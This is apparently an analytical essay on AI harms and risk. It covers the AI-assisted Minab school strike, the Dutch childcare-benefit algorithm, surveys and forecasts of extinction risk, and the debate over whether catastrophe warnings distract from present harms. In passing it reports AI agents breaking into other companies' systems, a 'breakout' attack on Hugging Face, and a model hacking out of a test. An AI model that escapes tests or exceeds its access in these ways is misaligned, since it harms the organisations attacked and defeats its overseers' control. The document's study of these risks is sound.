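On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are as high as 175.

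American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. With its help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

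The original mistake was an old record in which the military still listed the site as an Iranian military facility. An American analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but entered them in a tool not linked to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, adds that the database dates from the 1980s, depends heavily on manual entry, and should have been replaced years ago.

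Accounts differ on what the software contributed after that. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said that the compound was probably on a list people had compiled over decades and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thought AI might even have prevented the strike, because a simple internet search would have turned up the school. Seven months later, EconoTimes relayed a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had recommended the site for attack and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

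In both accounts, people created the faulty record and approved the strike. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the internal review, so its report that Maven recommended the site deserves more weight. But even if Maven did recommend it, officers working from the same list might have chosen the school anyway.

The software most plausibly mattered because of its speed. If a proper review of a target takes two hours, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or a full working day for 250 people. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. But the military could have checked a fixed site at any point in the years before the war, so the pace of the first day is only part of the explanation.

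Palantir and the Pentagon have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and staff now review planned targets more strictly. But The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the official databases, where the mistake began.

Public accountability has worked much less well. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. More than 120 days later, the military had published no findings. Members of Congress pressed for them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but they were still unpublished in late November. Amnesty International USA said the public had learned nothing about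 AI's part in the decision. Maven included Anthropic's model Claude, but even Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether the military had used Claude to choose targets.

### An older failure

Governments were making harmful decisions with software long before chatbots. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly during the 2010s. Many had to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of a missing signature, and went deep into debt. From 2013, a self-learning program helped choose which claims officials examined, and it treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

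The program was partly to blame, as were a very strict law, officials who ignored complaints, and judges who upheld the repayments until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The tax authority had used software to decide whom to suspect, and then gave those people little chance to show that the suspicion was wrong. STOC, by contrast, had more cases than it could handle because of AI.

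### Who notices and who can act

Of these cases, STOC most clearly shows the balancing feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual theories. Its committee foresaw the surge in papers and changed the rules before most of them arrived. The courts also responded quickly once they discovered false citations. Central Command took about seven months to overhaul its targeting and acted only after more than 150 people had died. Correcting the Dutch system took years.

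How quickly institutions adapt seems to depend a good deal on who suffers from the mistakes. STOC's committee members would have had to read the papers themselves, and they had the authority to change the rules. Judges are embarrassed when a higher court throws out their orders. Dutch parents had no say over the program that singled them out, and the families in Minab have no vote in the United States. These five or six cases suggest, but are too few to establish, that society will adapt to AI more quickly where it harms insiders than where it harms people with little influence.

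Kulveit and colleagues could also point out that some of the responses give AI more to do. STOC's reviewers may use AI to check papers that others wrote with it, and the military wants Maven to catch errors in its own intelligence. These checks may work very well, but the people in charge then need enough expertise to notice when the software is wrong. Similarly, STOC's videos are useful only while reviewers can still tell a good explanation from a bad one.

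All these problems were also fairly visible. A false citation or a destroyed school is hard to deny once somebody reports it. The gradual theories are mainly about losses that nobody notices, so quick responses to visible failures are only modest evidence against them.

### What the cases leave out

Case reports overrepresent failures. Charlotin's database, for example, counts the filings that went wrong but not those that went right. Several hundred bad filings would be alarming among 10,000 prepared with AI but trivial among 10 million, and we do not know which total is closer. Case reports can also understate the problem, since organisations have reason to hide their mistakes and some false citations will have gone unnoticed.

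The cases also do not show what would have happened without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, with no AI involved. To find out whether AI makes such disasters more or less common, researchers would have to compare the rate of civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, attempted a similar comparison for the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction. That is evidence against the claim that AI made the strikes safer, but other changes in the campaign could also explain the increase.

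Secondhand accounts can also make AI's role look more certain than it is. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that Maven "directly contributed" to the strike on the school. AI wrote the entry's summary, and the entry is dated April, six months before Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. A count of such entries would partly reflect what newspapers had assumed.

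Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, asked the US military about a man who died when the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The military replied that it could not tell whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning. Unless armed forces start to record which strikes use AI, nobody will be able to compare those strikes with others.

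## What experts and the public expect

Both those who fear an existential catastrophe and those who doubt it cite surveys of AI researchers in their support.

### Two large surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. The latest results, from 2024, appear in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title also calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey, from 2023, which received answers from 2,778 people, 15% of those contacted.

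One group of survey respondents estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. A group that considered only the next hundred years also gave a median of 5%, but the median was 10% when the question was specifically about humans failing to control AI. Taken literally, these medians are inconsistent, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But the answers differed less than the medians suggest. About 47% of people answered at least 10% to the general question and 51% did so for loss of control, a small difference that moved the median from 5% to 10%.

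The general question also covers a sudden takeover and a slow loss of influence, so someone who answered 5% might have had either in mind.

In April 2026, *Nature* reported that only about 3% of AI scientists named extinction as their main worry about AI. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, the researchers invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. (Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.) 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words.

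| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The ranking depends partly on how the researchers divided the answers. The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, and superintelligent or sentient AI add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true total may be lower, because one answer could count in up to three categories. The various kinds of misuse would likewise add up to nearly 25%.

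The question format matters even more. When the same survey offered a list of possible harms, 77% of researchers selected misinformation, according to Tech Brew (2025), although fewer than 9% had named it as their main worry in the open question. A low share there does not show that researchers dismiss a risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts' survey focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as if they could foresee the future. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that its survey had a much higher response rate than theirs, paid participants, and sent invitations that mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so safety enthusiasts cannot have produced that figure by answering in large numbers. But these respondents may have chosen 5% simply because it is a small, round number. Tim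 van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

### How 5% and 3% can both be right

Suppose 97 of 100 researchers think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and an 80% chance of flooding public debate with falsehoods, and they worry most about the falsehoods. The other three think extinction is 50% likely and worry most about that. The median estimate of the probability of extinction is then 5%, and 3% of researchers worry most about extinction.

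If the 97 lowered their estimate to 0.01%, the median would fall to 0.01%, but 3% would still put extinction first. Readers therefore cannot infer from the ranking that researchers consider extinction very unlikely, or from the median that they consider it the most pressing problem.

Grace and colleagues found both patterns in a single survey, which asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, and 73% did for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Ranked by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh and automation that leaves most people economically powerless ninth.

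A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. Researchers who give that figure but still worry more about misinformation may not rank their worries by expected deaths, or may not mean 5% literally. The surveys do not show which explanation is right.

### Why researchers disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, 10% of the 1,090 emailed, to find out why estimates differ so much. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that its users could always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

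The least concerned people were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. But the survey cannot show that learning them makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. About a tenth of respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly recruited through a fellowship programme to which Field belonged, and their answers alone would strengthen the link between familiarity and concern. The most concerned people knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

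Respondents also shared some common ground. While 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Opinion may have shifted since these surveys. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay described a slow catastrophe, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible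 loss of control "in the very near term".

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions are too different to measure a change in opinion, but one would expect a higher share in the later survey after a year of public warnings.

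### A panel of European policy experts

In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds. Traditional versions look for consensus, but a policy Delphi tries to bring out disagreements. In April 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues invited 203 specialists in European AI policy to take part in a policy Delphi, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). Of these, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, and 29 took part overall.

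In the first round, 55% of panellists were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, 46% about disinformation and 41% about algorithmic discrimination. Only 18% thought AI's risks to society over the next two decades would be extreme. Several panellists said nearer-term harms to society worried them more than existential risk.

These percentages are less precise than they look. With 22 panellists, 55% is twelve people and 18% is four, so one person changing their mind would move a result by about 4.5 points. Only two panellists came from industry. The study is more useful for the reasons panellists gave. They wanted more citizen participation in governing AI but did not expect to get it, and they thought enforcing the EU's rules would matter more than the rules' exact wording.

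### What the public expects

In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. The 53% is a share of respondents, not an estimate of the chance of extinction, and "somewhat likely" can mean very different probabilities to different people. The poll therefore does not show that the public considers extinction ten times as likely as researchers do.

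Most people also use AI without seeming alarmed. In the same poll, 85% of those who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can worry about a catastrophe and still use chatbots, since one person stopping would do almost nothing to prevent it.

Public preferences about government regulation are clearer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulations whose features varied randomly. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that put safety before innovation than one that did the reverse. The preference appeared in every country, although in China it was too small to distinguish from no preference. The regulations covered AI in workplaces, policing and war,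 so the result reflects views on ordinary and military uses of AI more than fear of extinction.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

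Survey respondents answered a version of Grace and colleagues' general question about extinction or disempowerment that assumed AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents stayed in the same range. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement.

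The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to use the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support an explanation.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so its opinions are weak evidence of what other people think. The change in opinion is more informative, but there was no comparison group, and people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The survey also ended with the event, so whether the change lasted is unknown. Still, some people's estimates moved a long way in about an hour, which is a reason not to treat any single estimate as a settled belief.

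### Forecasts of catastrophe and democratic decline

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who have made unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics). The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so their answers are probably more considered than most survey responses.

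The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a May and June 2026 survey about the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be about how fast AI will progress. Forecasters on both sides reasoned that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

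The survey also asked about democracies becoming authoritarian, the systemic harm that Kulveit and colleagues fear most from states. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten to stay about the same.

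The public was less pessimistic than experts and superforecasters about smaller disasters. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. This is hard to reconcile with the YouGov poll, in which most Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The samples differed and YouGov set no deadline, but people also seem to answer differently when asked for the probability of a specific event.

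### How forecasts have turned out

Two forecasting groups brought forward their dates for advanced AI in November 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"*.

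In 2022, Grace and colleagues' respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved to 2047. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but such a large revision also shows how uncertain the earlier date was. The question's wording made an even bigger difference. For machines able to do every occupation, which should mean almost the same thing, the 2023 date was 2116.

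Forecasters have predicted short-term technical progress in AI fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of those forecasters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI above 10%, so their fears did not prevent them from judging the next year's progress well. But their accuracy on benchmarks over one year is little evidence that they can predict a catastrophe decades away.

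Over longer periods, forecasters have often underestimated AI. Kestin and Soares point out that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports experts' 2025 estimates of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at about 30%, and another quarter at about 81%. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026. This is strong evidence for the higher estimate, though one result cannot prove a probability wrong.

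According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. Agents already often finish work of that length, so even 2028 may prove late. Other forecasts have been too early. In 2023, researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 than they had in 2016.

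Forecasts of AI's social consequences have been less accurate. The best-known example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, which were accurate about technology but mostly wrong about society. It can even be hard to tell whether a social forecast came true. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days later, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them. It would be much harder to judge whether a court or a democracy has stopped doing its job, so forecasters get little of the feedback on institutions that has helped them improve their technical predictions.

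## Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to future catastrophe takes attention or resources away from present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. One person can worry about both kinds of harm. The typical researcher in Grace and colleagues' surveys gives extinction a 5% chance but worries more about misinformation. Newspapers, donors and parliaments may find it harder to attend to both, because they have limited space, money and time.

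The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms has at least three versions. Gebru and colleagues, in their reply to the pause letter, were concerned with public attention. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, argues that such talk also shifts money and political attention. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, agreed in June 2023, saying that people were using a "ghost story" to hijack the debate about what regulation should solve. As El Louadi reports, she said in November 2025 that "AI is already killing us today", through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power. Finally, some critics believe that AI companies encourage talk of catastrophe because it serves their interests.

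Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Readers could stay worried about AI discrimination even if their parliament spent its only AI debate of the year on human extinction. A company could also profit from warning of catastrophe even if the warning didn't distract anyone from present harms.

### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from the press. Its premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects and that these effects distract from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. The table summarises their answers, which date from January 2025.

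| Claimed effect | Has it happened? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can go to both problems |
| Technology executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly, but academics and politicians also take part | Executives were already powerful | It could, but companies in most industries resist regulation |
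| Companies steer the debate towards future risks | There is little sign of it | Companies seem to use other tactics, such as restricting what staff may tell regulators | Yes, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | There is little sign of it | California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | It could in principle |

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation doesn't affect their reasoning, and they raise a question about causes that critics often skip.

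The lower half of the table is out of date. According to Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all urged a slowdown in September 2026 because of existential risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, but in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots and includes protections for children, so attention to catastrophic risk did not stop California's legislature, at least, from addressing present harms.

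Swoboda and colleagues also argue that attention is not always zero-sum. Suppose a parliament used to spend 10 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. After a wave of warnings about catastrophe, it spends 40 hours, 25 of them on present harms. The share spent on present harms has fallen from 100% to about 63%, but the time itself has more than doubled. Whether the warnings distracted from present harms still depends on what would have happened without them. If ChatGPT's popularity alone would have led the parliament to spend 30 hours on present harms, the warnings reduced that time by 5 hours.

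### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

An experiment can show whether talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

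Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news stories in the style of the New York Times. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

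| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone, so they adjusted for this. Only three of the changes in the table remained statistically significant. The headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm in both experiments that measured this, and more capable of immediate harm in the first. Overall, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

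The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the only result in the table that supports the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third experiment was larger and found no such fall. Its reported figures suggest a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so it probably would have detected a fall that large but could have missed a small one.

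A post on the forum LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, says these experiments show that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Her caution is justified, because participants gave their ratings just after reading five headlines, whereas the public has seen such headlines for years. Every group, including the control group, had also lived through the warnings of 2023, so comparing the groups could not reveal any distraction those warnings had already caused. Rating scales also let people express more concern about everything at once, whereas someone with one evening to write to a politician has to choose a subject.

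### Messages that move people to act

A later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose. In October 2025 it tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The study aimed to find which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

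Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches rose only in late August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

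These results show which messages people say would move them, but the researchers did not check whether anyone then signed or wrote anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so one poorly received line about AI as a therapist pulled down the whole average for mental health. The scores are relative, so a message about extinction could come last and still persuade some people.

Trippenbach and colleagues worry about extinction, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because they think public pressure over everyday harms will lead to regulation that also reduces catastrophic risk. If they are right, warnings of extinction are more likely to waste campaigners' effort than to distract the public from present harms. However, a law that protects children from chatbots or workers from layoffs may do nothing about a model that can hack its way out of a test.

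### Where the money goes

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that concern about the far future has attracted "outsized resources". They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed to AI safety research. They also cite the funder's fellowship programme, which placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy.

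The $336 million shows that safety research is well funded, but that money was diverted from present harms only if the donors would otherwise have spent it on them. Open Philanthropy also funds work on pandemics and global health, so the money might have gone to those causes instead. Funders of work on present harms did not withdraw after the warnings of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public. These figures cover less than a year after the warnings, so they cannot rule out a slower shift of funding away from present harms.

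Müller and Spielkamp's more fundamental objection is to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose 10<sup>16</sup> people might live in the future if humanity avoids extinction. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million lives on average, more than almost any hospital could. Müller and Spielkamp argue that anyone who calculates this way will always put present harms second, however serious they are.

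This is a fair criticism of one way of setting priorities, which some influential donors use. But a person can worry about extinction without counting future generations. A policy that cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save, on average, 8 million people who are alive today. The disagreement is then about whether the policy would have that effect, which depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is.

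Müller and Spielkamp also describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with an existential threat. They think this path gets too little attention because it is hard to model. It closely resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

### What governments took up in 2026

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, thinks people should worry about the apocalypse, but he told Mills that he was also worried about "1,000 other things" (*AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, 2026). He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

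The American government's main AI initiative of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did not address present harms. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. None of these deadlines concerns work, privacy or discrimination.

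The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, which began in the summer under ordinary consumer-protection law, covers both kinds of concern. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents and privacy policies, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026).

The EU's AI Act covers everyday uses such as hiring as well as the most capable models, but enforcement has advanced unevenly. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). The Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission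 proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027.

The record so far looks bad for people who care most about discrimination and work, but talk of catastrophe does not seem to explain the European delay. The Commission said that technical standards were not ready and that it wanted to reduce the burden on business. It proposed the delay nine months after the Paris summit, where governments had shifted their attention away from existential risk. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and President Trump revoked all of it in January 2025. In both places, pressure to deregulate seems to explain the weaker protection better than competition between present harms and catastrophic risks does.

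Governments also had a practical reason to focus on advanced models in 2026, because AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. These break-ins are present harms, since organisations had to deal with them, but people also cite them as evidence of a future catastrophe. A regulator that investigates them is therefore not obviously neglecting present harms.

Some local authorities acted on present harms just as warnings of catastrophe peaked. In September 2026, New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Education Week, September 2026). School boards are not responsible for preventing extinction, so warnings about it take up less of their time. Distraction seems more plausible in a national legislature, where one committee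 may handle every AI bill.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot settle the matter, because legislatures respond to party leaders, lobbyists and recent events as well as voters' opinions. Voters' concern about discrimination could stay the same while a committee dropped its bill on the subject. Researchers could count hearings and bills on discrimination, privacy and work before and after each wave of warnings, and compare legislatures where the warnings got more or less attention. They would have to allow for whatever set off each wave. In September 2026 that included a real attack on Hugging Face, which would have changed legislators' priorities even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

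### The comparison with tobacco

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, argues that companies promote talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation. It starts with a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. Other industries later copied them.

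Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies are doing something new by exaggerating a future danger so that current harms look small and only the companies seem able to control the technology. He notes that executives such as Elon Musk signed the call for a pause in March 2023 but none of them paused. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning, then praised voluntary rules the companies had designed.

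The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because cigarette makers said their product might be safe, while AI executives say theirs might kill everyone. Kayser-Bril acknowledges the difference and adds that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. If frightening the public were good for business, other industries would probably have tried it. The evidence about motives is also much thinner. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their strategy, but Kayser-Bril has no such documents and infers AI companies' strategy from its timing and from who benefits. The Federal Trade Commission's demands could eventually produce better evidence.

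Lennard also argues from timing, pointing out that executives issued their warnings in September 2026 just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But that opposition had been growing for some time, so almost any date would have looked suspicious. She accepts that AI shares fell during the same days. This counts against the idea that the warnings were meant to attract investors, though a few days of trading are weak evidence about the long run. Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed.

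*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) is more concerned with language than with motives. Sinha says that worries about safety "completely hijacked" the debate in September 2026, as they have about once a year since the pause letter. Words such as "rogue" and "breakout", which reporters used for the attack on Hugging Face, suggest a mind with plans of its own. Sinha argues that such metaphors misdirect public concern and mislead lawmakers. Someone who asks what the agent wanted may indeed forget to ask who gave it internet access, but in this case American and European regulators went after the companies. President Trump's decision to call all AI "super intelligence" has also had less legal effect than one might fear. His order told federal agencies to use the new term but left the legal definition alone, according to *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026).

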